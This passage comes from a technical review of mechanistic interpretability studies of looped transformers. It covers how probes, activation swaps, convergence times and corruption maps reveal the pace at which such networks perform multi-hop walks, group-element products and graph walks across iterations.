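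This seed may follow the same path but store the middle nodes in a form that a linear probe can't separate, or at a token position that the probes don't read. It may also use an algorithm that skips those nodes. The probes can't distinguish these cases, so there is no basis for assigning hops 2 to 7 to iterations in this seed, however accurate its answers are.

### The untied comparison

At a learning rate of 0.001, the untied 32-layer network fails to solve the task in all five seeds, and every shallower untied network also fails. The 2 × 16, 4 × 8 and 8 × 4 models each solve it in at least four of five seeds. The 16 × 2 model has the same effective depth but runs its layers only twice, and it never solves the task.

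The untied network can represent a solution, however. At a learning rate of 0.0003, it solves the task in four of five seeds, against five of five for the 4 × 8 model, and at 0.0001 each solves it in one of five. The looped model's advantage is that it learns at a wider range of rates. Weight sharing may not be the only cause, because the looped models also have iteration embeddings and start with some of their weights at zero. The advantage also does not carry over reliably to larger cycles. With 32 nodes, the 4 × 8 model learns walks of up to six hops in one seed, one hop in another and none in the third, while the untied network learns one hop in all three. These counts come from small samples, and Sesodia and colleagues note that the same seed can reach a different depth on another type of graphics processor.

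The successful untied networks perform the walk differently. The table shows the layer at which each hop of a four-hop walk becomes decodable when both kinds of network train at the lower learning rate of 0.0003.

| Network and seed | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped 4 × 8, seed 42 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped 4 × 8, seed 43 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped 4 × 8, seed 44 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
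| Untied, seed 42 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, seed 43 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, seed 44 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

Except for one early first hop, every hop in the untied networks appears at layer 25 or later, and successive nodes are often only one or two layers apart. A hop therefore doesn't inherently need the three or four layers it takes in the looped models. The first 24 layers may still contribute, because the probes read only one position and these layers could be preparing the edges elsewhere in the prompt.

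Sesodia and colleagues also trained the untied network at the higher rate with an extra loss on the outputs of layers 8, 16 and 24. Two of five seeds then solve the task, and their nodes become decodable much earlier, at layers 16, 17, 20 and 28 in one seed and 10, 17, 22 and 24 in the other. Each node becomes decodable later than the one before, forming a staircase, even though the layers share no weights. A staircase alone is therefore poor evidence that a network repeats one update. Unlike these networks, the looped models form a staircase without a loss on intermediate layers.

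### Nodes that remain after the walk has passed

In one seed of the 4 × 8 model, the output head follows an eight-hop walk closely. If the loop stops after iteration t, the head outputs the node of hop t. It gives the correct node a probability of 0.53 after iteration 4 and is certain of it, to two decimal places, after iteration 7. In one seed of each other model, the head also reveals some hops. The 2 × 16 seed outputs hop 6 after iteration 8, and hop 7 after iterations 10 to 12. The 8 × 4 seed favours hop 4 after iteration 2 and hop 6 after iteration 3, which suggests two hops per pass. In all the other seeds, the head outputs only the final answer, so reading the head alone would not reveal a walk.

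The head stops outputting a node almost as soon as the walk has passed it, but the node fades gradually from the residual stream. In the 4 × 8 seed, the head never gives more than 0.10 of its probability to nodes already passed, though probes can still decode them. Sesodia and colleagues define a node's retention as the number of iterations after its peak for which its selectivity stays at or above half the peak. Averaged over the first seven hops of an eight-hop walk, retention in the 4 × 8 model is between 1.7 and 2.6 iterations, depending on the learning rate and on how they fit the probes.

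Because a network can retain earlier results, an analyst can easily assign a step to too late an iteration. Suppose a 4 × 8 network holds z_5 after iteration 5, and z_3 is still decodable. An analyst who probes only at this point might conclude that the network has just completed hop 3. Copying the whole vector from a donor with the same permutation would seem to confirm this, but only because the vector also contains the donor's z_5.

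If, after iteration 5, the analyst replaces only the directions that hold z_3 and the output stays the same, the swap may have come too late. Repeating the swap after iteration 3 tests this. If the output then changes, the network used z_3 between the two swap points. If neither swap has an effect, the probe may have found a by-product that no later layer uses.

A late swap that does change the output is also ambiguous. The network may still be using the old node, or the directions for z_3 may overlap with those for z_5, so that the swap also damages the current node, z_5. Probing for z_5 immediately after the swap would reveal this damage.

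Ordinary transformers show the expected loss of influence. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports interventions on untied models that follow chains of facts. Changing the entity reached by the first hop has the strongest effect in the first layer and little effect in higher layers. Changing the second entity has an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3.

### Swaps with the same and with different permutations

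Sesodia and colleagues ran their main swap experiment on the 4 × 8 model with six-hop queries, using 400 pairs of prompts that gave 2,000 answers. The donor and receiver prompts had the same permutation but different start nodes. The swap covered the last position before the answer and the first answer digit.

In seeds 43 and 44, every answer is the donor's once the swap comes after iteration 2. In seed 42, the share of donor answers reaches 100% only when the swap comes after iteration 6. In seed 45, the share is 97% after iteration 2. In seed 46, where the network answers only 76% of the queries correctly without a swap, it stays between 46% and 70%. An untrained network outputs neither prompt's answer.

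The result shows where the network keeps the information that distinguishes the two walks, but not how many hops the donor had made, because both walks follow the same edges. The receiver's prompt still contains the receiver's start node, so a network that reread that node on each pass, like the squaring network described earlier, would return to the receiver's answer. Seeds 43 and 44 do not, so from iteration 2 on the two copied positions determine which walk they finish.

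In the other experiment, the two prompts have the same start node but different permutations, so it tests whether the network outputs the composed answer. The network rarely does. The share of composed answers reaches 19% in seed 42, for swaps after iteration 5, and never exceeds 6%, which is about chance, in the other four seeds. The 2 × 16 model, which Sesodia and colleagues tested on eight-hop queries, does no better than chance in any seed.

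### Why composed answers are rare

Sesodia and colleagues mention the low share as a caveat and offer no explanation. What follows is analysis, not one of their findings.

The scoring appears to assume the one-to-one assignment of hops to iterations. The comparison ends at iteration 5 because a swap after iteration 6 or later makes the composed node the donor's answer, which is the result of counting one donor hop per iteration in a six-hop walk. The number of scored cases also supports this reading. If a swap after iteration 1 counted as zero donor hops, the composed node would always be the receiver's answer, and the rule for excluding such cases would leave none for that iteration, but most of the 2,000 remain.

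The probes, however, detect no completed hop after iteration 1 in any 4 × 8 seed. On four-hop queries, the one-to-one assignment counts at least one more hop than the probes detect after each of the first three iterations. Let r be the receiver's permutation, d the donor's, and s the start node. A network that composes the two walks perfectly but has made only two hops by iteration 3 would output r^4(d^2(s)), while the scoring counts r^3(d^3(s)) as correct. The two coincide only if both cycles have the same edge out of node d^2(s), which happens about once in 15 cases, so perfect composition would look like chance.

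This explanation also fits the differences between seeds. Seed 42 is the only one whose fourth hop arrives in iteration 4, as the one-to-one assignment requires, and the only one that rises above chance. The mismatch is larger in the 2 × 16 model, where one seed has reached only hop 6 after iteration 8. The evidence is indirect because the detailed onsets come from four-hop queries and the swaps from six-hop ones. Walks may also differ in speed within a single network, as Wu, Hu and Zhang found for graph walks. If so, no single assignment would score every pair correctly.

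A wrong assignment probably doesn't fully explain the result for seed 42. If the one-to-one assignment is about right for this seed by iteration 5, a network that composes should score far above 19%. But seed 42 is also the seed where, even with a shared permutation, the answers don't all match the donor's until the swap is made after iteration 6. Before then, part of what determines its answer must be at positions the swap doesn't change, which would also lower the composed share.

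The same argument doesn't work for seeds 43 and 44, where copying the two positions is sufficient from iteration 2 on if the prompts share a permutation. In those seeds, the alternative explanation to a wrong assignment is that the network has no reusable state for the current node. The copied vectors might instead contain the place of the next edge in the donor's prompt, or some of the donor's upcoming edges. Either would let a swap succeed between prompts with identical edge lists.

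Recording all the outputs, not just the composed answers expected under one assignment, would help a lot to distinguish between these explanations. A six-hop walk has seven candidate nodes, r^(6−j)(d^j(s)) for j = 0 to 6, and the analyst can choose prompts in which all seven differ. Probes on the donor run show how many hops it has made by the swap. The best time to swap is after iteration 2 or 3, when a walk is under way but far from complete.

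| Most common output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Composed node for the j that the probes find | The original scoring used the wrong assignment |
| Receiver's own answer (j = 0) | Progress is held at positions that the swap leaves alone |
| Donor's own answer (j = 6) | The copied state includes the donor's edges or its answer |
| None of the seven | The copied state makes sense only in the donor's prompt |

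If the last result occurs, repeating the test with aligned edge lists would show whether the state holds an edge position. If the receiver's own answer dominates, the analyst can copy more of the query's positions and see when the composed answer appears.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, used several of these controls on a looped model that follows chains of facts stored in its weights. They paired runs by how far the probes could follow each chain, not by iteration alone. At the start of iterations 1 to 5, the typical chain had reached 0, 1, 3, 5 and 8 entities, so assigning one hop to each iteration would have been far off. They then took the part of the state that encodes the current entity, at a single token position, and replaced only that part with its counterpart from a donor run. The network gave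 the answer implied by the donor's entity in 79% to 99% of cases.

That figure has the same limit as a shared-permutation swap, because donor and receiver had the same remaining relations to follow. The other control is more useful here because the donor had reached the same entity as the receiver through different relations. Swapping the entity's part of the state preserved the receiver's answer in more than 99% of cases, so the later iterations depended on the entity and hardly at all on the route to it.

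For permutations, the equivalent donor has different edges, but its walk has reached the same node as the receiver's after the same number of hops. If the copied state holds only the current node and the hop count, the output should still be the receiver's answer after the swap. If the state also holds the donor's edges, the output should change to the donor's answer.

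## Multiplying group elements: a solved prefix that grows with each iteration

The comparison by Sesodia and colleagues could not separate the effects of the iteration budget and the block's depth. Zhang and colleagues kept the block fixed and varied only the budget. They trained about 170 small networks, most of them looped, mainly to multiply sequences of group elements. They found that the number of steps per iteration closely follows the budget. Their paper is a preprint. Its tasks are synthetic and its largest networks have about 25 million parameters, so it offers no direct evidence about large language models.

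### Prefix products and four ways to compute them

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into another, such as the permutations of a few objects, where combining two permutations means carrying out one and then the other. The network receives a sequence of elements g_1 to g_n. At every position i it has to output the product of all the elements so far,

p_i = g_1 ∘ g_2 ∘ … ∘ g_i.

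Suppose the letters start as ABC and four inputs swap the first two letters, the last two, the first two and the last two, in that order. The letters become BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB, and the network has to give these four answers at positions 1 to 4. The order of the swaps matters, because swapping the last two letters before the first two gives CAB after two swaps instead of BCA.

Step i of the obvious algorithm multiplies p_(i−1) by g_i. Training supplies every p_i as a target, but only at its own position and after the last iteration. The loss therefore determines the position where each result must end up, but not the iteration at which it first appears there.

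The groups differ in theoretical difficulty. S_4 and S_5 contain all permutations of four and five objects (24 and 120 elements), and A_5 contains the 60 permutations of five objects made of an even number of swaps. Z_60 is addition modulo 60. The simplest task, parity, is to determine at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd.

Some of these tasks have a constant-depth shortcut, an algorithm whose number of layers doesn't grow with input length. For parity, attention can count the ones at all earlier positions at once. In the three-letter example, the network first counts swaps to find whether the cyclic order of the letters is reversed, then adds up the rotations with signs that depend on the first count. Groups that break down into commutative parts like this are called solvable, and S_4 is one of them. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with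 Frozen Language Models* (2026), constant-depth shortcuts exist for solvable groups, but the shortcuts that trained models learn fail on inputs longer than those seen in training. S_5 and A_5 are not solvable, and under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed-depth transformer can track S_5 over arbitrarily long inputs.

A parallel scan works for every group, because (g_1 g_2)(g_3 g_4) equals g_1 g_2 g_3 g_4. According to *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025), a scan computes all prefixes in a number of sequential steps proportional to the logarithm of the length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a transformer version in which each position holds the product of the last 2 elements after one layer, the last 4 after two layers and the last 8 after three, so the solved prefix doubles with every layer.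 *T^2MLR* (2026) describes this method as the shallowest known solution for S_5 that transformers can learn.

A serial network extends the solved prefix by a fixed number of positions on every pass. Zhang and colleagues call the edge of this prefix the computation frontier. The remaining possibility is gradual refinement, in which the network roughly guesses all positions and improves the guesses until they stop changing.

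### Convergence time

To tell these algorithms apart, Zhang and colleagues apply the output head after every iteration and record when each position settles on its final answer. Let ŷ_i(t) be the output at position i after iteration t, for an input of length n that the network solves. The convergence time is

τ(n, i) = the smallest k such that ŷ_i(t) = ŷ_i(T) for all t ≥ k.

If the outputs at one position over six passes are ACB, CAB, BCA, CAB, CAB and CAB, its convergence time is 4. The correct answer after pass 2 doesn't count, because the output changed again. The largest convergence time over all positions, τ_max(n), is the number of passes the whole input takes, and it would grow differently with n under each algorithm. The values in the table are illustrative.

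| Algorithm | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-depth shortcut that needs two passes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scan with one doubling per pass | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Serial, one position per pass | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Serial, two positions per pass | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Refinement should also give a constant τ, so τ can't distinguish it from a shortcut. For a serial network that advances v positions per pass, τ(n, i) is about i/v, which corresponds to the step assignment a(i) = ⌈i/v⌉. Since τ relies on the output head, it gives only the latest pass on which the network can have finished a product.

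The calibration used parity networks that receive one new token per iteration. Position i can't depend on token i before it appears, so the computation has to be serial, and τ_max grows by exactly 1.00 iterations per position. The shortcut controls were parity networks trained with 12 iterations at every length. Their τ_max grows by 0.39 to 0.41 iterations per position over the narrow range of lengths they solve. The paper's introduction describes these controls as flat, which is inconsistent with those slopes, although the fixed budget does eventually cap τ_max. The calibration shows that τ detects a serial computation, but not that it stays flat on a genuine shortcut.

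### Speed under different budgets

The main comparison uses S_4 and a two-layer block. During training, inputs have up to 32 elements and the budget is a fixed multiple of the input length. Speeds are medians over test lengths of 16, 32 and 64, with the range over runs in brackets.

| Budget | Runs | Positions per iteration | Step assignment | Layers per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2n | 4 | 0.51 (0.51–0.52) | a(k) = 2k | 4 |
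| T = n | 2 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | a(k) = k | 2 |
| T = n/2 | 4 | 2.00 (1.93–2.13) | a(k) = ⌈k/2⌉ | 1 |
| T = n/4 | 2 | 4.00 (3.60–4.00) | a(k) = ⌈k/4⌉ | ½ |

With T = 2n the network takes about two passes per step, and with T = n/4 it completes four steps in each pass. Matching each iteration to one step is correct only for T = n. An analyst who did this for the slowest networks would look for p_8 after iteration 8, when those networks had reached only p_4. The last column also shows that the number of layers per step is not fixed, since the same kind of block takes anywhere from half a layer to four layers.

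These results fit what Zhang and colleagues call the budget law. The speed is about n/T, the lowest speed at which the network can finish in time. Across 23 networks and eight levels of n/T, the measured speed is proportional to (n/T)^0.98 (95% confidence interval ±0.04 on the exponent, R² = 0.99). This fit is much stronger evidence than any single row of the table, since two rows contain only two runs each.

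It is less clear why networks don't finish early, because the loss doesn't penalise doing so. The authors suggest that training prefers simpler updates and that advancing fewer positions per pass is simpler. They have not shown that faster solutions are equally easy to learn under the same budget, so they treat the law as an empirical regularity.

Retraining results support the idea that the iteration budget itself causes the speed. When networks that had learned A_5 with T = n were trained further with far fewer iterations, their speed rose from 1.0 to 2.0, and all four still solved the task. The same change raised the speed of S_4 networks from 1.0 to 2.4, and making the budget generous again lowered it to 1.2. Further training can therefore make a network's step assignment wrong, even if the network still solves the same task in the same serial way.

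#### Exceptions to the rule

On A_5, networks follow the rule at low demand, with speeds of 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90 when the demand n/T is 0.5, 1 and 2. At a demand of 4, they reach only about 2.5. The paper attributes this limit to the size of the multiplication table, which has 60 × 60 entries for A_5 and 24 × 24 for S_4.

Parity networks deviate in the other direction and never drop below about 1 to 1.5 positions per iteration, however many iterations they have. Attention can combine several bits in one pass without extra computation, so going slower would not make the update simpler. On a parity task with many iterations available, an analyst should therefore expect the network to finish early and do nothing in the remaining iterations.

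The rule also assumes that the demand is the same at every length. In one set of runs, the budget was ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3 iterations, give or take one. That is about 5 iterations for 4 elements and 8 for 32, so the demand rises from about 0.8 to 4 positions per iteration. The 16 small S_4 networks learned a median speed of 2.00 (1.86 to 2.42), which is too slow for the longest training inputs.

This budget is enough for a parallel scan, which needs only five doublings for 32 elements. The networks still learned a solved prefix that grows linearly with each iteration, so they made errors at late positions. Adding learned positional encodings, which would help a scan pair the right positions, didn't change this. The authors conclude that weight sharing biases training towards serial solutions, whereas ordinary transformers tend to learn scans on such tasks.

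#### A similar frontier in addition

*Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition* (Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found that the solved prefix grows roughly linearly with iterations, without tying the number of iterations to the input length. Its one-layer looped networks add two decimal numbers, written with the units digit first, and learn at each token when to stop. Each successive digit of the answer becomes readable at a later iteration, in the same narrow band of iterations where the state changes most, and the network stops soon after. Networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits stay above 99% accuracy up to 34 digits.

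The network may not need to pass a carry from digit to digit to produce this frontier, because it writes the answer one token at a time and already has the earlier digits in its input when it computes the next one. In 23 + 18, the units digits 3 and 8 and the written answer digit 1 are enough to show that the carry is 1. The growing number of passes could instead come from searching for the right pair of digits, since the network has no positional encodings. Ibrahimli and colleagues describe their evidence as observational and say that causal interventions are still needed.

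### Extra iterations complete late positions

If a network has a linear frontier, stopping it early should leave the first positions correct and the rest wrong. The S_5 networks show this almost perfectly. They were the hardest to train, and learned the task only after a long first stage on products of two elements. They then trained with T = n and reached a speed of 1.0. The table gives the average accuracy over all positions on inputs of 32 elements for these networks, for a perfect frontier that advances one position per pass, and for the S_4 networks with the logarithmic budget.

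| Iterations at test | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_5, trained with T = n | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.99 | |
| Perfect frontier, speed 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | |
| S_4, logarithmic budget | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

On inputs of 64 elements, twice the longest training length, the S_5 networks get 51% of positions right after 32 iterations but only 64% after 48. A frontier that advanced one position per iteration would reach 75%. So the frontier keeps its speed up to about position 32, where the training lengths end, and slows down soon after.

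The S_4 networks train with about 8 iterations at this length, and after 8 they get 0.69 of the positions right. After 16 iterations they get 0.97 right, so the late positions were merely unfinished at 8. Even at 2.42 positions per iteration, the fastest speed measured in this group, 8 iterations would finish only about 19 of 32 positions, or 0.60, so the networks must also get some positions beyond the solved prefix right.

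After 16 iterations their accuracy declines again. The finished state is therefore not a fixed point for these networks, and the walk algorithm with a stopping rule would not describe them beyond 16 iterations. The accuracy of the Z_60 networks falls much further, from 0.74 after 16 iterations to 0.05 after 48. Zhang and colleagues propose stopping after ⌈n/v⌉ iterations, since the speed v can be measured on short inputs. In their tests, this comes close to the best possible choice.

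Extra iterations can also help for other reasons. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained looped networks to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps, with one iteration per swap and a loss only on the final arrangement. They tested one network on 20 to 40 swaps. It got 20.0% of the arrangements entirely right with one iteration per swap, 29.4% with 1.25 and 24.4% with 3. They interpret the gain as a sign of refinement, because extra iterations would not help a network that makes exactly one swap per iteration.

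These accuracies don't settle the matter, because they come from a single seed and a frontier that falls slightly behind on long inputs would also benefit from 25% more iterations. The training task also puts less pressure on the network to work serially. An ordinary transformer with seven layers solves inputs of 2 to 10 swaps perfectly, and the loss doesn't score the arrangement after each swap. Measuring τ on a network trained this way would also be difficult, because only the final arrangement has a position where the output head is trained to predict it. *PAR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains iteration k to output the state after k operations, so the loss imposes the one-to-one assignment.

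### Mapping the damage from a corrupted state

All the evidence so far comes from reading outputs. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the computation happens at the frontier. They replaced the state at a single position i after iteration t with one from another input, ran the remaining iterations and recorded which positions became incorrect.

Suppose a network makes exactly one step per pass. If the analyst corrupts position 5 after pass 3, the network hasn't computed p_5 yet, so p_5 and everything after it are likely to come out wrong. Corrupting position 5 after pass 5 has the same effect, because the network is about to use it to compute p_6. After pass 8, however, the network has already used p_5 and positions 6 to 8 hold their own results, so only position 5 is wrong. On a map of positions against iterations, the boundary between corruption that spreads and corruption that doesn't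 should therefore move one position per pass, or v positions per pass if the network makes v steps per pass.

In such maps of two networks, changes earlier in the sequence affect unfinished positions but not finished ones. The boundary between finished and unfinished positions moves at the same speed as measured separately from the outputs. This agreement supports reading τ as the timing of the computation itself, at least for these two networks.

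They also report that damage never reached an earlier position in any of the 72 combinations they tested. This adds little, because the architecture almost certainly guarantees it. Without positional encodings, a transformer can tell the order of its tokens only if no position attends to later ones, in which case a change at one position cannot affect earlier ones.

Replacing the output of one module at a time shows which parts of the block carry information between positions. Nearly all the damage to other positions comes from replacing the first layer's attention output, which has about ten times the effect of replacing the second layer's. If this also holds for networks that finish several positions per pass, they can't be computing p_5 and then reading it to get p_6 within the same pass, because each pass has effectively one round of communication. Position 6 could instead read p_4 and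 g_5 together, or it could have combined g_5 and g_6 on an earlier pass, before the frontier reached it.

In either case, a(5) = a(6) = 3 correctly describes when a network with v = 2 finishes both products, but the claim that it carries out steps 5 and 6 in turn would be false. Looking for the partial product g_5 ∘ g_6 at position 6 before pass 3 would help decide between the two possibilities. An analyst would need a probe for this, because the output head outputs only complete prefixes.

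### A network that repairs transplanted results

The same kind of corruption affects the corrupted position itself very differently across networks. In this test, the stored p_i is replaced after the frontier has passed position i, and position i's final answer is checked for correctness.

| Network | Wrong at the corrupted position | Expected if the replacement stays |
|---|---|---|
| S_4, logarithmic budget | 0.95 | 0.96 |
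| S_4, T = n/2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| S_5, T = n | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A_5, T = n | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The last column gives the calculated chance that a product from another input is correct, which is 1 in 24 for S_4, 1 in 120 for S_5 and 1 in 60 for A_5. The S_4 and S_5 networks store a result once and never check it again, so the damage is as great as it can be. Of the networks tested, only the A_5 network restores the correct value within an iteration.

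They then transplanted the solved prefix of a donor into a receiver after iteration 16. An S_4 network keeps the donor's answers at 97% to 100% of the transplanted positions and matches the receiver's own answers at 5%. The A_5 network instead returns to the receiver's own answers at 99% of positions and keeps the donor's at 2%. The 5% and 2% matches are about what chance would produce.

The A_5 network has a frontier that advances one position per pass, so its state holds p_16 after iteration 16. When an analyst swaps p_16 at that point, the network recomputes the result, and the receiver still gives its own answer. A wrong step assignment would produce the same final output, so an analyst who looks only at that output could wrongly conclude that the network stores p_16 elsewhere or computes it later.

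To do that, the network must still have access to the receiver's information after the swap. If the swap replaces every position of the prefix, the only source is input injection, which supplies the tokens again on every pass. A network that makes one step per pass could then redo the first 16 products in 16 further iterations. If the swap leaves some positions unchanged, those could also supply the information. In either case, the swap has changed only one of the network's several copies of the information.

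Several changes to the experiment would reveal or prevent a repair. Reading the output immediately after the swap shows whether the donor's value was briefly in place. Repeating the swap after every remaining iteration keeps the network from restoring its own value. If the network uses p_16, position 17 should then give the composed answer, the donor's p_16 multiplied by the receiver's g_17. In networks with input injection, swapping in the donor's tokens along with its state removes the source of the repair. The percentages for the S_4 network cover only the transplanted positions, so they don't show whether later positions give the composed answer.

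Ordinary language models show a related effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers and found that later layers partly compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same for individual attention heads across many models, though the compensation is incomplete and noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that removing a component can therefore make it look less important than it is, and can also mislead the analyst about what it did. An ordinary transformer needs a different, later component to make up for the loss, whereas a looped network can run the same layers again.

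### Why late iterations carry no trace of the algorithm

An easier way to look for steps is to skip an iteration and see whether the answer changes, or to compare the states of successive iterations. Zhang and colleagues prove that once the state has reached a fixed point, an unchanged answer and similar states don't imply that the network has no distinct steps.

Let G(h) = F(h, x) be one pass on a given input x. If the state after iteration m is h* and another pass leaves it unchanged, so that G(h*) = h*, then the state is h* after every later iteration.

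Skipping some of these later iterations applies G to h* fewer times, which still gives h*, so the output stays the same. The state at each of these iterations is h*, so the similarity between any two of them is perfect. Anything else that depends only on the state and the input is also identical across them, including the attention patterns and the block's Jacobian, which describes how a small change in the state affects the next state.

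The argument doesn't use the states before iteration m. From iteration 4 on, the readings are identical for a network that walks four hops in four passes, one that makes all four hops in its first pass, and one that gets its answer without any walk.

A nearly constant state has nearly the same effect as a constant one. If each late pass changes the state by at most ε, skipping k of them shifts the input to the remaining passes by at most kε. As long as the block doesn't push nearby states apart, the final state also shifts by at most kε. The proof requires the same function G on every pass. With iteration embeddings, as in the permutation models, h* would have to be a fixed point for each embedding involved.

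*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) had already proved part of this result. It shows that a layer's attention pattern changes from one iteration to the next by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input, and that several looped language models settle into fixed points.

#### Sixty-four networks with identical training accuracy

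To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped networks on parity and on adding 1 to a binary number. They varied input injection, positional encodings and the budget, with four seeds for each combination. All 64 networks solve every input of the training lengths. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, and seeds of the same combination can score as far apart as 0.10 and 0.95.

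None of the measures based on skipping or similarity reflects these differences. Fifty of the networks solve enough of the longer inputs to be tested by skipping iterations, and in all fifty, skipping one iteration never makes a correct answer wrong. The similarity of successive Jacobians is between 0.85 and 0.99 in every network. No similarity measure has a rank correlation with generalisation above 0.32 in absolute value.

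The fixed-point argument is a plausible explanation because in all 64 networks the state changes by less than 1% per iteration over the last third of the run. However, generalisation is only an indirect test of a measure. Two networks can use the same algorithm but differ in how well it works on long inputs, so a measure could describe the algorithm correctly and still fail to predict generalisation.

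Skipping iterations is informative if it happens early enough in the run. The test skips one, two or four iterations in a row, starting at every possible point. A network with a frontier tolerates this only after the frontier has reached the end of the input, while one that refits its whole answer on each pass tolerates it at any point.

They also compared early and late measures in three more groups of 16 seeds each, using only inputs of the training lengths to predict accuracy on longer ones. The main text gives the test lengths as 64 and 128, but an appendix gives them as 32 and 64, and 32 is a training length. The table shows rank correlations with that accuracy.

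| Measure | S_4, logarithmic budget | A_5, T = n | Parity, T proportional to n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the input that the frontier covers within the budget | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of successive states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of successive Jacobians | −0.61 | −0.79 | 0.11 |

The A_5 column shows that similarity measures can be informative. Only about a third of A_5 networks learn to chain products, and the others never get past the second position. The networks that fail also stop changing early, so high similarity identifies them. But high similarity only shows that a network has stopped changing, and it would be just as high for a network that stopped because it had finished.

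## Graph walks: one model that advances at different speeds

In most of Zhang and colleagues' networks, the solved prefix grows by about the same number of positions on every pass. Wu, Hu and Zhang found less regular behaviour in looped models that walk through a graph. Networks with the same design and budget learn different speeds, and some change speed partway through a walk. Wu, Hu and Zhang also trained maps that alter the state between two passes to control how far the next pass advances.

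### Speeds that vary between networks and between passes

Each prompt lists the edges of a graph and gives a start node and a hop count from 1 to 8. The model applies a two-layer block eight or six times, and the loss compares the requested node only with the output after the last pass. The update is h(t) = F(h(t−1)), without an iteration embedding.

Wu, Hu and Zhang tested twelve eight-pass networks and five six-pass networks on eight-hop queries, using every start node of 512 unseen ten-node cycles. They applied the output head after each pass and recorded the most frequent output over the 5,120 walks. The table gives that output's distance from the start node. These distances were calculated by counting back from the correct answer, at distance 8, using the published changes between passes.

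| Networks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight passes, five seeds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Eight passes, two seeds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Eight passes, seed 11 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Eight passes, seed 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Six passes, three seeds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | | |
| Six passes, seed 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | | |

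The other four networks pause, jump or have ties. With eight passes for eight hops, the budget law of Zhang and colleagues predicts one hop per pass. Five seeds move at that speed, but two move twice as fast and then stay at the answer for three passes. On this task the budget seems to set only a minimum speed, and the random seed strongly influences the rest.

Therefore, no single step assignment fits all the networks from the same training procedure. A one-to-one assignment measured in one seed would be wrong for the next. Some networks also don't advance at a constant speed. In the six-pass network with seed 6, the results of hops 1 to 8 first appear after passes 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6. This is still a valid step assignment, but the passes don't all make the same update to the current node.

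The paper's main text shows the one-node and two-node trajectories side by side as evidence that the computation varies within a single model, but according to its appendix, they come from separately trained networks. It remains open whether two walks in the same network can move at different speeds. If they can, no single assignment of iterations to algorithm steps would work even for one network. The readouts can't settle this because they combine all 5,120 walks and keep only the most frequent output, and many walks could be ahead of or behind that output.

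The readouts may also miss nodes, as they do in most of Sesodia and colleagues' seeds. The output of the network with seed 0 jumps from distance 1 to distance 8, but the network may still follow every edge without the head outputting the nodes in between.

### A trained map that sets the length of the next hop

Without an iteration embedding, any difference between two passes must come from the state that enters them. Wu, Hu and Zhang investigated how much of the state has to change, mainly in the six-pass network with seed 6.

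They let the network finish an eight-hop query, froze its weights and ran one more pass. Before this seventh pass, they applied a learned linear map to the state,

h(7) = F(J(h(6))), with J(h) = h(D + AB) + b.

Here D scales each of the 256 coordinates, AB is a correction of rank 48, and b is a constant vector. The map treats every token position separately, so it can't look up an edge elsewhere in the prompt, and the frozen block has to do that.

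They trained a one-hop version of the map J to make the extra pass output the successor of the answer, and a two-hop version to make it output the node after that. On the cycle 0 → 1 → … → 9 → 0 with start node 0, the answer is 8, so the targets are 9 and 0. On unseen graphs, the one-hop map reaches its target in 99.6% of cases and the two-hop map in 98.2%.

Without a map, the seventh pass already outputs the successor in 48.2% of cases. The answer is therefore often not a fixed point for this network, although Wu, Hu and Zhang describe the readouts as eventually settling on it.

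#### Using the maps more than once

The maps do not keep working indefinitely, as they should if the state after a controlled pass were just like h(6) with a different current node. Applying the one-hop map twice reaches the correct node in 93.6% of cases, and applying the two-hop map twice does so in 68.1%. Order also matters. Applying the one-hop map and then the two-hop map is right in 65.3% of cases, and the reverse order in 74.5%, although both should end three hops further on.

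After three uses, accuracy is 56.3% for the one-hop map and 23.6% for the two-hop map. After eight uses, both are at about 10%, which is chance level for ten nodes. For mixed sequences of eight maps, the network is more accurate with no map (16.2%) than with the maps (10.1%), partly because the target is sometimes a node it already outputs.

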